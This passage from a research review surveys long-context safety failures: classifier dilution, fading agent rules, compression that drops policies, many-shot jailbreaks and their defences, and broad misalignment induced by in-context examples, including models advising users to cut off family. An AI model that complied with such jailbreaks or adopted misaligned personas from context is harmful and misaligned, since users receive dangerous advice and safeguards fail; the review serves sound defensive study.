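The simplest remedy for dilution is to split the text. Chen and colleagues split each input into pieces of 64 to 512 words, ran the classifier on every piece, and labelled the whole input unsafe if any piece was classified as unsafe. Splitting can raise an unsafe sentence's share of the text being classified from 0.1% to 20%.

Their other method, attention-head sharpening, leaves the text whole and changes how certain attention heads weight it. Before a head turns its scores into weights, the method divides them by a number τ below 1. If a head gives each token of an unsafe passage 10 times the weight of an ordinary token, setting τ to 0.5 raises that ratio to 10², or 100. For a passage of 50 tokens in a text of 32,000, the passage's share of that head's attention rises from about 1.5% to 13.5%. The method works only with open classifiers because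 it requires access to the model's internals.

For each classifier, the researchers chose the best settings based on the text's length and whether it was a prompt or an answer. If the unmodified classifier had already flagged a text, they kept that verdict. The table gives averages for six classifiers. F1 is a score from 0 to 100 that combines recall and precision for unsafe text.

| Measure | Original | Split text | Sharpened attention |
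|---|---|---|---|
| F1 on new passages in neutral text | 64.9 | 82.0 | 76.4 |
| Many-shot harmful prompts caught | 73.6% | 100% | 79.8% |
| Safe texts wrongly flagged | 16.9% | 29.4% | 21.9% |
| Text processed at 32,768 words, relative to the original | 1 | 2.9 | 1.8 |

Across all five benchmarks, splitting improved the main score by an average of 21.8 points, and sharpening improved it by 12.6. The weakest classifiers gained the most, while splitting made almost no difference to PolyGuard. The perfect score on many-shot prompts is less impressive than it looks because that benchmark contains no safe prompts, so a classifier that flagged everything would also score perfectly.

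The false alarms are a predictable cost of splitting. If a classifier wrongly flags a harmless piece with probability *f*, and errors on different pieces are independent, it wrongly flags a text of *N* pieces with probability

1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

If each piece has a false-alarm rate of *f* = 0.1% and errors are independent, a safe text split into 256 pieces has a 23% chance of being flagged. In the tests, splitting safe texts of 32,768 words into 128-word pieces caused false alarms on 58% of them, compared with 35% for 512-word pieces. Larger pieces dilute harmful passages with more harmless text, so a developer has to choose between missing more harmful text and blocking more harmless text. Splitting could also miss harm that is apparent only when passages from different pieces are read together.

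### Rules in a growing conversation

A rule can lose its influence on a model over a long context, just as a harmful passage or a user's preference can. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, ran 4,416 trials with 12 models, each acting as an agent that investigates a fault in a web application. Early in the conversation, the agent reads a file with eight rules about its writing. Three require something, such as including the incident number, and five forbid something, such as using bullet points. At some point between turn 5 and turn 25, the agent has to write a detailed report on the fault.

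Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of reports at turn 5 but only 33% at turn 16, and included the incident number every time. Two of the other three models with separate figures for each rule showed the same pattern. Gemma 4 31B followed nearly all the rules at every length. A developer who checks only for required text could miss that an agent has begun breaking prohibitions.

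It is less clear that safety rules would fade like this. A ban on bullet points works against the model's habits when it writes a long report, whereas a ban on revealing passwords may agree with its training. Gamage argues that the same mechanism should affect both but acknowledges nobody has tested whether they decay at the same rate. The rules that faded also came from a file, and developers usually train models to give a system prompt more authority than a file.

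Gamage attributes the decline to dilution, but the study's control suggests that content matters more. In the main condition, the agent had descriptions of 20 additional cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens in all. These made Gemini 2.5 Flash 12.7 points and Llama 3.3 70B 7.3 points more likely to break a prohibition while meeting every requirement. For these two models, Gamage also tried 20 neutral descriptions, which were on average somewhat longer. If the amount of text were the main cause, these should have had at least as large an effect, but the content of the cloud descriptions accounted for 62% to 100% of it. Gamage didn't run this control on the models whose compliance with the ban on bullet points declined.

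How far back information appears in a conversation may matter less than one would expect. *ProactBench* (2026) tested whether models used details that a user had mentioned earlier. For 15 of 16 models, the number of turns since the user mentioned a detail did not reliably predict failure. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, each additional turn lowered performance by about 3.3 points. Turns are a rough measure of distance, since one may be a short sentence and another a long file. The study also tested personal details rather than rules.

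*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) analyses how a fixed prompt loses influence as later text accumulates. Giving the prompt's tokens extra weight removed or reversed this loss, which supports dilution as the mechanism. The paper also describes attention alone as a misleading measure of influence, because some tokens attract a lot of it without carrying information specific to the prompt. Attention measurements like those in *LongGuard* therefore need support from interventions, which Chen and colleagues provided.

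### When software shortens the context

Many agent systems shorten long contexts by replacing old messages with a summary. This might keep rules from weakening as the context grows, but it can also remove them. *Governance Decay* (2026) tested this across seven model families and four methods of summarising. Agents that refused a forbidden action while the policy was in their context performed it after a summary had left the policy out. Being good at finding information in long prompts doesn't help an agent in this case, because the policy is no longer there to find.

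Some systems instead convert text into a compact numerical form that the model takes directly as input. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) found that this compression lowered one Mistral model's refusal rate on harmful prompts from 62.8% to 10.9%. With a different compression method and a newer version of Mistral, the rate fell from 20.5% to 9.0%.

Shortening the context can also make agents less competent. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), success fell as tasks required more steps, and it fell faster when the software compressed the context. Padding lowered success overall but did not make it fall faster as steps were added. These tests measured task completion rather than safety, but they are another reason to distinguish a conversation with many steps from one that merely contains a lot of text.

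### Whether length or content matters more

Kim and colleagues found in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* that context length mattered more than whether the examples were harmful, but Dai and Patel found that harmful and benign examples had different effects.

The two studies are less contradictory than they seem. Kim and colleagues' main tests combined long text with an instruction to misbehave, and their models largely resisted when an ordinary, safe instruction replaced it, so the main results concern that combination. They also used only 50 harmful requests. At a success rate of 50%, that sample gives a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, which could hide a moderate effect of content. Their models were versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 from 2024. They measured how often attacks succeeded, whereas Anil and colleagues' power law describes the NLL of harmful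 answers.

Studies without a hostile instruction mostly find that content strongly affects safety. GPT-4o was less safe with a relevant document than with an unrelated one of equal length, and cloud-tool descriptions weakened safety more than neutral ones. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes similar results for sycophancy from 80,433 trials by Prasad (2026). In those trials, whether the earlier conversation leaned towards agreement or correction mattered much more than its length, which had a reliable effect only in smaller models.

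A memory test most clearly separates the effect of length from the effect of competing text. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) gave small models a sentence containing a secret code and, at the end of the prompt, asked for the code. With 32,000 tokens of neutral text around the sentence, Qwen2.5-1.5B was still right at least 96% of the time. When the surrounding text was instead 8,000 to 32,000 tokens of sentences in the same format as the one containing the code, its accuracy was between 11% and 21%. Nearly all of the drop in accuracy came from sentences that gave a different code for the same item.

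In an earlier experiment, Du and colleagues hid the added text from the model's attention but kept the gap in position that it created. Accuracy still fell, which seemed to show that length alone hurts. But a large empty gap is a poor test of ordinary length, because it is unlike anything in a model's training. When Liu repeated the experiment on the secret-code task, hidden text lowered accuracy by 46 points at 32,000 tokens, while the same text left visible did not lower it. However, added length did hurt on a test of general knowledge, where 4,096 tokens of blank space lowered the same model's accuracy from 59.1% to 36.0%.

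Liu's result seems to conflict with *LongGuard*, where neutral text greatly hurt performance, but a difference between the tasks could explain this. A question about the code for a particular item gives the model words to look for, while a classifier has to notice that something is wrong without knowing what. Refusing a harmful request at the end of a prompt is probably closer to Liu's task, because the model has just read the request. The classifier's task is probably more like remembering a prohibition from much earlier in the context that the request doesn't mention.

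An experiment to settle the dispute would compare prompts of equal length that contain neutral text, benign demonstrations or harmful ones, with the same requests and the same ordinary system prompt throughout. The two explanations predict different results:

| Material in the prompt | If length is the cause | If content is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | harmful compliance rises with length | little change |
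| Benign demonstrations | the same rise | little change, or a fall |
| Harmful demonstrations | the same rise | a much larger rise |

Another set of prompts would keep the number of harmful demonstrations fixed and add increasing amounts of neutral text, either before the demonstrations or between them and the request. Both versions would add the same length and dilute the demonstrations equally, so any difference in results would be due to position. Repeating all the tests with a hostile instruction would show whether that instruction explains Kim and colleagues' result.

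The study would need current models and far more than 50 requests. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in compliance from 20% to 25% would require about 1,100 requests per condition, or fewer if every condition used the same requests. The study should also record the negative log-likelihood of harmful answers, how useful the harmful answers are, and performance on harmless tasks. Otherwise a model that had stopped working, as Grok 4 Fast seems to have done at 200,000 tokens, could look like one whose safety training had failed.

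## Can narrow bad examples affect answers to unrelated questions?

The many-shot experiments tested whether examples of harmful compliance make a model comply with more harmful requests. Bad examples on one topic might also affect a model's answers on every other topic. Researchers first saw this after fine-tuning. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models on coding tasks in which the assistant supplied insecure code without warning. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment* that the models sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice when answering questions unrelated to code. Most papers call this emergent misalignment. It is also called broad misalignment, meaning bad answers to questions unrelated to the examples that induced them.

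How often broad misalignment appears depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance. The rate also depends on what the examples imply. When users in the training data asked for nearly the same insecure code as material for a security course, broad misalignment largely disappeared.

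Nadaf distinguishes two explanations for why narrow bad examples affect answers to unrelated questions. On the inference account, the model treats insecure code without a warning as evidence about what kind of person wrote it, and its revised picture of that person affects its answers on every topic. On the accumulation account, the effect on other answers is a by-product of training, because some of the weight changes that help a model write bad code also alter its other behaviour.

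Examples in a prompt don't change a model's weights, so the accumulation account can't explain their effects. Afonin and colleagues (2026) nevertheless found that such examples can cause broad misalignment, which suggests that it can arise during inference, without further training. But their prompts presented the bad answers as a pattern to continue, so it was unclear whether merely reading the harmful text would have had the same effect.

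### The same advice in two forms

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, tested this by presenting the same eight pieces of bad advice, about either risky investments or extreme sports, in two ways. In one version, the advice appeared as the assistant's own past answers to users' questions, followed by a new question. In the other, the same words appeared as excerpts from documents for the model to consult, without the users' questions.

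The researchers then asked Gemini 3.1 Pro 64 questions about matters such as wishes, philosophy, money and health. They repeated the test with ten separate sets of eight examples per topic, which gave 640 answers for each version. Claude Opus 4.8 scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, so that nonsense would not count as misalignment.

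Some of the 64 questions were close to the topic of the bad advice, so Liu and colleagues also analysed a subset of 35 that excluded anything related to money, physical risk, medicine, illegality or vulnerable people.

| Bad advice and questions | As past answers | As documents | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, all 64 | 30.6% | 0.6% | 30.0 (19.8 to 41.1) |
| Finance, strict 35 | 28.6% | 1.1% | 27.4 (14.9 to 41.4) |
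| Sports, all 64 | 32.3% | 0.8% | 31.6 (22.0 to 41.6) |
| Sports, strict 35 | 31.4% | 1.4% | 30.0 (17.7 to 43.1) |

The gap hardly shrank on the strict questions, so the model wasn't just giving more bad advice about money or sports. One question was about feeling isolated after moving abroad. Gemini recommended cutting off all contact with friends and family at home when the bad advice appeared as past answers, but suggested learning some of the language and gradually getting to know people when it appeared as documents.

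The gap was positive for all ten sets of examples on both topics, though its size ranged from 11 to 41 points for finance and from 20 to 44 for sports. If the presentation made no difference, all ten gaps would have the same sign only about 0.2% of the time. However, misaligned answers did not increase on about 40% of the strict questions.

To check the scores given by the language model judge, Liu and colleagues had two people independently label 320 of the answers without knowing which version had produced them. A third person settled the few disagreements. Based on the human labels, the misalignment rates were 31.3% for finance and 26.3% for sports when the advice appeared as past answers, and 0% and 1.3% when it appeared as documents. The judge flagged about 85% of the answers that people considered misaligned and rarely flagged any others, so its misalignment rates are, if anything,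 slightly too low.

### Examples to continue and evidence to consult

Unlike the other version, the documents had a heading and lacked the question-and-answer form, but neither difference explains the result. Gemini gave no misaligned answers in 128 attempts when question-and-answer pairs were labelled as negative examples, and only one when the label described them as other people's cases.

A two-by-two test separated the content from the invitation to continue it. The documents contained either harmful advice or safe advice of nearly the same length, and the prompt either presented them neutrally or asked the model to carry on in the same manner. The table gives the rate of misaligned answers to the 35 strict questions:

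| Documents | Presentation | Finance | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Neutral | 0.0% | 1.4% |
| Harmful | Invitation to continue | 54.3% | 54.3% |
| Safe | Neutral | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Safe | Invitation to continue | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Only the combination of harmful content and an invitation to continue it had a large effect. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, this is less surprising than it may look, because a model that simply follows instructions would also give reckless advice when asked to imitate examples of it. The first experiment is more informative about in-context learning because the model was not explicitly told to imitate the examples.

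The Bayesian account offers a reason why past answers and documents have different effects. Using the numbers from the earlier worked example, eight bad answers would raise the probability that the assistant is reckless from 0.1% to about 87%. But a careful assistant is as likely as a reckless assistant to be given a document full of bad advice, so the document is no evidence about the assistant and the probability stays at 0.1%. *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* similarly describes models as tending to adopt a persona consistent with the behaviour in their context.

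Another experiment by Liu and colleagues doesn't fit this explanation well. They put the bad advice in the assistant's real earlier turns, which should be the best evidence of what the assistant is like. With a neutral final message, Gemini gave misaligned answers only 4.8% of the time for finance and 1.0% for sports, and Grok 4.1 never did. On the same questions, Gemini had given misaligned answers 53% to 68% of the time when the demonstrations were laid out as a pattern to complete. So whether the prompt sets up a pattern to continue seems to matter more than who wrote the earlier answers.

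The supposed source did matter for Grok once the prompt included an explicit invitation to continue:

| Model and topic | Advice in the assistant's earlier turns | Advice in results from a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, finance | 52.4% | 44.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, sports | 45.7% | 45.7% |
| Grok 4.1, finance | 35.2% | 1.0% |
| Grok 4.1, sports | 19.0% | 1.9% |

Gemini's rates were similar for both sources, while Grok's dropped to nearly zero when the advice came from a tool. Grok's difference between sources was large but not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, partly because the experiment used few independent groups of questions.

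### When every example is harmless

Liu and colleagues conclude that harmful content is necessary but not sufficient for examples to affect answers to unrelated questions. The claim that it is necessary holds for advice and documents, but not for every kind of prompt. Kim, Berczi and Ududec gave models biographical facts that all pointed to one person, none of them harmful in itself. Across nine such people and thirteen models, it took 3 to 10 facts for a model to answer as that person more than half the time. When the person was known for harmful views, the model expressed them in up to 80% of its answers to unrelated questions, whereas with a harmless person its other answers stayed almost entirely aligned.

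An earlier report of this work, *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* by Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026), found that facts about Adolf Hitler in the prompt lowered Llama 3.3 70B's average alignment score on 38 varied questions from about 91 to 74 out of 100. Lists of German cities, Israeli dishes or bird names had essentially no such effect, even with 90 examples, although fine-tuning on those lists had broadly changed models' behaviour in earlier studies. The researchers suspect that examples in a prompt need to point to a character the model has already learned well in training.

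This fits the inference account better than a rule about harmful text, because the effect depends on the character the examples suggest, and harmless details can suggest a harmful one. It also fits the curve Bigelow and colleagues proposed, in which a behaviour changes little at first and then quickly becomes dominant as evidence accumulates.

### Which models are affected

Gemini was by far the most susceptible model in Liu and colleagues' study. They also used examples that stated false beliefs instead of giving dangerous advice, and these produced a smaller gap of about 16 points in Gemini. The other commercial models showed weaker effects or none:

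| Model | Examples | As past answers | As documents | Answers per version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 | Finance | 10.9% | 0% | 128 |
| Grok 4.1 | False beliefs | 12.5% | 0% | 128 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Finance | 1.6% | 0.8% | 128 |
| Kimi K2.5 | False beliefs | 6.2% | 0% | 128 |
| GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 | Finance or false beliefs | 0% | 0% | 32 |

The zeros in the last row come from a quick screening test. They rule out an effect as large as Gemini's, but not a small one. A model with a true rate of 5% would still have a 19% chance of giving no misaligned answers in 32 attempts. The results also don't cover models released since the study.

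Several open models from the Qwen and Mistral families showed no consistent difference between the two versions with up to 128 examples. Most refused or became incoherent when given long runs of reckless answers. A model that resists one kind of example may not resist another. In Berczi and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 was less affected than Llama 3.3 70B by facts about Hitler but more affected by examples about a fictional killer robot.

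### Why more examples did not do more harm

In the many-shot experiments, adding harmful examples generally raised compliance with harmful requests. If broad misalignment worked the same way, it should also increase with the number of examples. Liu and colleagues varied that number in Gemini, using one set of examples for each topic. The table gives the share of coherent answers that were misaligned when the examples appeared as past answers:

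| Examples | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 48 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 40.6% | 39.7% | 39.7% | 27.4% | 9.4% | 14.1% | 7.8% |
| False beliefs | 3.3% | 16.1% | 14.3% | 17.2% | 15.6% | 9.4% | 12.7% |

With financial advice, the effect was at full strength with two examples, held steady up to eight, and then faded as the prompts grew longer and refusals became more common. With false beliefs, it rose between two and four examples and then changed little. In neither row did more bad examples consistently do more harm.

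There are at least two possible reasons for the decline with financial advice. A long run of reckless answers may make the prompt look like an attack, which would trigger the model's safety training. Alternatively, the extra examples may narrow what the model infers. Two bad answers about money could come from an assistant that is reckless about everything, but 64 in a row look more like the work of a bad financial adviser. The second explanation predicts normal answers to unrelated questions, so the rise in refusals points to the first.

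Liu and colleagues don't attribute the decline to the number of examples, because they tested only one set per topic, so the particular examples added or the length of the prompt could also have caused it. The many-shot experiments also measured a different outcome, help with harmful requests. A prompt with 64 bad examples might therefore be less likely than one with two to produce a reckless answer about loneliness, but more likely to produce help with a crime. No experiment has measured both outcomes in the same model as the same examples accumulate.

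### Role-play or a deeper change

Broad misalignment caused by a prompt looks much like that caused by fine-tuning, but the underlying change may be different. In a reply to a reader who had tried to replicate the Hitler experiment, Berczi's team described the effect as "largely role-play". The models often recognised that the prompt hinted at a character and then played it.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to estimate whether the model represents a statement as true. Prompts and examples that made a model speak as a historical figure such as Darwin changed its statements but had little effect on the probes' estimates. Fine-tuning that caused broad misalignment had a much larger effect. In Llama 3.3 70B, this fine-tuning moved false statements about historical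 atrocities and their perpetrators 28% of the way from where the probe placed false statements to where it placed true ones. But the tests with examples used historical figures, so they don't show how eight pieces of reckless advice would affect the probes' estimates.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, also argue that the two effects differ. After fine-tuning on insecure code, models gave more harmful answers to questions whose internal representations were close to those of the training data. The average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.75 across four models. With eight bad answers in the prompt instead, the average was +0.43. But those eight answers were about general topics, and distance was apparently still measured from the insecure code. There is little reason to expect bad answers on general topics to have the most influence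 on questions that resemble code. A fairer test would use the same examples in the prompt and in training.

Nadaf's results suggest that the two effects could nevertheless share a basis. In Qwen2.5-14B, Nadaf found a small set of internal directions that distinguish a reckless speaker from a careful one. These directions were largely the same across four unrelated domains and existed before any fine-tuning on bad data. Blocking them during fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, but also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour. Adding them to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. A prompt might activate the same directions, but Nadaf did not test this. Li and colleagues doubt that any single direction causes every case. When they took a direction from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from one trained on bad medical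 advice, misalignment rose from 4.5% to 15.3%.

Even when misalignment comes from training, the prompt can determine whether it appears. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful answers. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but the rate was 22.3% when the prompt asked for answers in a code-like format that resembled the training data. A developer who tested only the standard questions would have concluded that the model was safe.

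### Marking the material as evidence

Reckless advice affects a user in much the same way even if the model was only playing a role. The distinction between examples and evidence is therefore useful to anyone building a system that puts outside text into prompts, such as an assistant that searches documents before it answers.

Liu and colleagues simulated such a system using a collection of documents, half of which were harmful. When the prompt presented the retrieved documents as evidence, Gemini gave unsafe answers to 1.0% of finance questions and 2.6% of sports questions. When it presented the same documents as behaviour to follow, the rates were 18.8% and 54.5%. These questions were on the same topics as the documents. The effect on unrelated questions was much weaker for finance, where it was not statistically significant.

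The researchers also tested whether a developer could protect a model with a system message that marks the outside material as untrusted evidence. They took two kinds of prompt that caused broad misalignment in Gemini and ran them with and without the system message, keeping the user's message the same. Without the system message, between 40.0% and 56.2% of answers were misaligned, depending on the prompt and topic. With it, none of the 105 answers in each of the four test cells were misaligned, though with that sample size the true rate in a cell could still be as high as about 3.5%. In separate tests with the protection in place, the model could still find a piece of information that appeared only in the untrusted text.

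Liu and colleagues caution that this is not a general defence. They put the label marking the material as evidence in the system message, so the test can't separate the effect of the label from the effect of the system role's authority. They tested the defence only on Gemini and only against fixed prompts, not against attackers who adapt to it or work over several turns.

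## What keeps the benefits of examples and limits the harm?

Suppose a bank puts 50 sample replies in its assistant's prompt so that the assistant picks up the bank's tone. An attacker who fills a prompt with harmful answers relies on the same ability to learn from examples. A developer could stop the attacker by making the model ignore all examples, but then the bank's examples would stop working too. Developers therefore need to test any defence with both harmful and useful examples.

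Ackerman and Panickssery ran into this problem when they tried to protect Llama 3.1 8B by adding steering vectors to its internal activations. The vectors were meant to help the model tell a user's text from its own. At every layer and strength they tried, the vectors either were too weak to stop the attack or also disrupted ordinary learning from examples. They had more success with training, although earlier researchers had found it disappointing.

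### Training on short attacks

Ordinary safety training had not changed the exponent, so Anil and colleagues also trained models directly on many-shot attacks. Each training prompt contained 1 to 10 examples. There were eight kinds of prompt, since the example requests, the example answers and the final request could each be harmful or benign. In all eight, the models learned to give a benign final answer. The researchers then tested these models with up to 30 examples.

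Supervised fine-tuning on these prompts raised the intercept but hardly changed the exponent. Reinforcement learning on a smaller Claude 2.0 model gave the same result. In that training, attacks of up to ten shots replaced the usual harmlessness prompts, and a preference model penalised harmful answers. Varying the share of attacks in the training mix, up to half, made no qualitative difference.

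Enough fine-tuning also changed the effect of examples of benign answers, which no longer made such answers more probable. The model may have already learned to give benign answers, so the examples had nothing to add, as in the earlier calculation where good behaviour started at 90%. But the result would be the same if the model had stopped learning from good examples. Testing it on a harmless task it had never seen would have better distinguished between these explanations.

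Anil and colleagues concluded that none of this training gave lasting protection, though they left open whether a qualitatively different kind might.

### Training on long attacks

Panickssery, who had worked on that study, returned to the problem with Ackerman in 2025. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples. Some were attacks containing 8 to 49 harmful answers or 8 to 65 insults. Each attack ended with a proper refusal or a polite reply, and the model learned only from that last message. The other examples were ordinary conversations and a few number puzzles, which they included to preserve the model's conversational skill and in-context learning.

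The researchers also tested input sanitisation, in which the company hosting a model strips from a user's text the special markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. Invented answers are then no longer formatted like the model's own earlier replies, though an attacker can still label them differently. The researchers assumed attackers would do this, so they used made-up labels in half of the training attacks.

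The table shows how many responses Claude Sonnet 3.5 judged appropriate after the longest attack, which had 28 examples for the third set of questions and 48 for the others.

| Test set | Original model | Markers removed | Retrained | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, first set | 56% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Harmful questions, second set | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful questions, third set | 79% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
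| Insults | 4% | 27% | 100% | 99% |

The second and third sets came from sources the researchers had not used for training, so the protection also worked on new questions. Removing the markers alone stopped harmful answers but did much less to prevent insults.

The NLL results contradict those of Anil and colleagues. On a chart with logarithmic axes, a negative slope means that harmful answers become more probable as examples are added. For insults, the slope was −0.013 in the original model, −0.013 with the markers removed, and 0.001 after retraining. For the second and third sets of questions, the retrained model's slopes were 0.010 and 0.002, so additional examples no longer helped the attack. Only the first set kept a negative slope, −0.011, even though its questions most resembled the training data.

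The retrained model did mostly well in checks of ordinary use. Of 200 harmless requests that sound harmful, it wrongly refused significantly fewer than the original model did, and it still refused harmful ones. The two models did equally well on a test of in-context learning, in which the researchers showed them up to 64 strings of ones and zeros, each translated into the words "even" and "odd", and gave no instructions.

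The retrained model was slightly worse at everyday chats, where a judge usually preferred the original model's replies. It explained less and used fewer lists. But its refusals were more specific to the request, and on one set the judge preferred them by 67% to 15%. Ackerman and Panickssery expect that more varied conversations in the training data would fix the change in style.

The in-context learning test used only one artificial task, and the training data included similar puzzles, so the test doesn't show whether the bank's 50 sample replies would still set the assistant's tone.

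### Why the two studies disagree

| | Anil and colleagues | Ackerman and Panickssery |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 2.0 family | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Examples in each training attack | 1 to 10 | 8 to 65 |
| Longest test | 30 examples | 48 examples |
| Effect of training on the exponent | little or none | reduced or removed |

Ackerman and Panickssery report that the retrained model resisted new kinds of attack only when its training data included made-up labels. This is plausible, because a model trained on attacks in only one format may learn to recognise that format instead of learning to distrust the examples.

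Attack length could also explain much of the difference. Anil and colleagues tested attacks three times as long as any in their training data, while Ackerman and Panickssery tested only lengths within their training range. Perhaps training flattens the curve over the lengths it covers and does little beyond them. If so, both results are correct.

A model with only 8 billion parameters may be easier to protect, since larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had larger exponents. Removing the markers during sanitisation might also do less for a stronger model, because Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that their small model was bad at working out unfamiliar labels. When Anil and colleagues replaced the usual labels with unrelated words, Claude 2.0's internal representations of those words came to match the real labels within a few exchanges. Changing the labels shifted the intercept but not the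 exponent.

No one has varied these factors one at a time. A good start would be to train one copy of a model on attacks with up to 10 examples and another copy on attacks with up to 50, then test both on attacks with several hundred.

### From 48 examples to thousands

Ackerman and Panickssery worked with a context window of 8,192 tokens, although other researchers have since run the same model with 256 examples. For the first set of questions, Ackerman and Panickssery projected that the retrained model would start giving harmful answers at roughly 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. That is about four times their window but only about 3.5% of the input that GPT-6 Astra accepts.

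The projection also assumes that the line stays straight. Under the Bayesian law, it could stay flat for a long time and then drop. In the earlier example, an unwanted behaviour has a prior of one in a million, the evidence favours it three to one, and the efficiency coefficient is 0.1. After 48 examples the behaviour's probability is only 0.02%, so the line looks flat. At about 126 examples the odds are even, and by 200 the behaviour is almost certain. A flat line over 48 examples could therefore mean that the model no longer learns from harmful examples, or only that the behaviour started with a very low probability.

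Ackerman and Panickssery acknowledge that the curve might turn downward later, but note that Anil and colleagues saw no change of slope into the hundreds of examples. Those models had not had the new training, however. Ackerman and Panickssery also suggest that training on longer attacks might solve the problem if it appeared.

A higher floor K in the power law also flattens the line, so a flat line doesn't prove that the exponent has changed. In the earlier example with an exponent of 0.25, going from 1 example to 16 halved the NLL from 2 to 1. With a floor of 10, the NLL would fall only from 12 to 11, and a straight line through those two points would give an apparent exponent of about 0.03. Anil and colleagues saw no significant change in the floor during their own training. But a developer would welcome either change, because no number of examples can push the NLL below K. So the dispute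 over the exponent matters less than whether harmful answers become probable enough to appear at any prompt length the model accepts.

The toy models of Arora and colleagues support the idea that training can do more than lower a behaviour's starting probability. In them, DPO weakened the models even on the kind of text it was meant to favour. Training hard enough to remove a bad behaviour could therefore also damage good ones, which is another reason to test both.

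### Refusal examples compared with warnings

A developer can also defend a model through the prompt, without retraining. Anil and colleagues compared two such defences on Claude 2.0. The first added 20 examples of refusals before the user's prompt. The second added a warning before the prompt, and a shorter reminder after it, that the model might face a trick and could refuse. Against an attack with 205 examples, the refusals lowered the attack's success rate from 61% to 54%, while the warnings lowered it to 2%. The pattern was similar for shorter attacks.

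Instructions may be stronger than examples, since a warning states the rule outright, whereas the 20 refusals were outnumbered ten to one by 205 harmful answers. But the warnings may also have worked better because of their position. All the refusals came before the attack, while one of the two warnings came after it, right before the model's answer.

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* helps distinguish between these explanations. Its method, SafeEnd, adds one fixed example of a harmful request being refused. The table shows how often 32-example attacks succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B, depending on where this example was placed.

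| Position of the refusal example | HarmBench requests | AdvBench requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 74.8% |
| Before the attack | 58.0% | 69.0% |
| In the middle of it | 42.5% | 51.2% |
| After the real request | 4.2% | 4.5% |

One refusal placed at the start helped about as little as the 20 refusals had with Claude 2.0, but one placed at the end worked nearly as well as the warnings. Position therefore seems to explain most of the gap between refusals and warnings, which fits Dai and Patel's finding that the last examples have the most influence. Neither study put a warning and a refusal in the same place, so it is still unclear which is stronger.

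The paper explains the attack as a kind of temporary fine-tuning. In this account, each harmful example shifts the model's internal representation of the final request away from the region that triggers refusals, and one refusal example shifts it back. The claim about harmful examples has some support, since the representation moved steadily as the number of examples rose from 1 to 16. The claim about the refusal example can't be right as stated for models like Llama, which process text from left to right. A refusal that comes after the request can't change how the model has already represented the request, only what the model writes next. And if the shifts simply added up, a refusal at the start should have worked just as well.

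A simpler explanation may be that placing anything between the real request and the answer disrupts the attack. The comparison of positions cannot rule this out because it did not include a harmless example in the final slot.

Against longer attacks, with up to 256 examples, SafeEnd kept success rates at or below 4.2% on Llama and 3.5% on Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 were already fairly resistant. At 256 examples, SafeEnd lowered the rate from 10.7% to at most 2.1% on Gemini and from 12.1% to at most 2.5% on DeepSeek. The rates without SafeEnd are somewhat uncertain, because the paper gives Qwen's rate at 32 examples as 39.5% in one place and 22.0% in another, where it reaches 39.5% only at 256 examples. All these models are from 2025 or earlier.

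The measured side effects were small. Llama's average score on seven benchmarks fell from 33.9 to 33.6, and its rate of wrongly refusing harmless requests in one test rose from 9.0% to 9.2%. With MUSE, a training method designed for attacks spread over several turns, the many-shot attack still succeeded 25.0% of the time, and wrongful refusals rose to 28.0%. Ackerman and Panickssery's training reduced wrongful refusals, so training against attacks doesn't always cause over-refusal.

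None of the reported checks on SafeEnd measures whether the model still learns from a user's own examples. This is a serious gap because the defence relies on the model giving heavy weight to what comes last, which could also weaken what it learned from the bank's sample replies. A developer would also want to know how well the defence works against attackers who know about it.

### What a standing warning costs

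Anil and colleagues did not measure how their warnings affected harmless requests, and they named this as the next thing to study. Warnings may also work better on some models than on others. *PANDAS* (2025) found that a similar written reminder became less effective on Llama 3.1 8B as the number of harmful examples grew.

The best figures on the drawbacks come from tests without many-shot attacks. In *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) added one sentence to the system prompt of three Qwen3 models, telling them not to answer questions that break the rules.

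| Model | Safe answers to harmful requests | With the sentence | Harmless requests refused | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65.7% | 77.9% | 6.0% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.9% | 84.2% | 5.1% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 73.8% | 88.7% | 5.9% | 14.4% |

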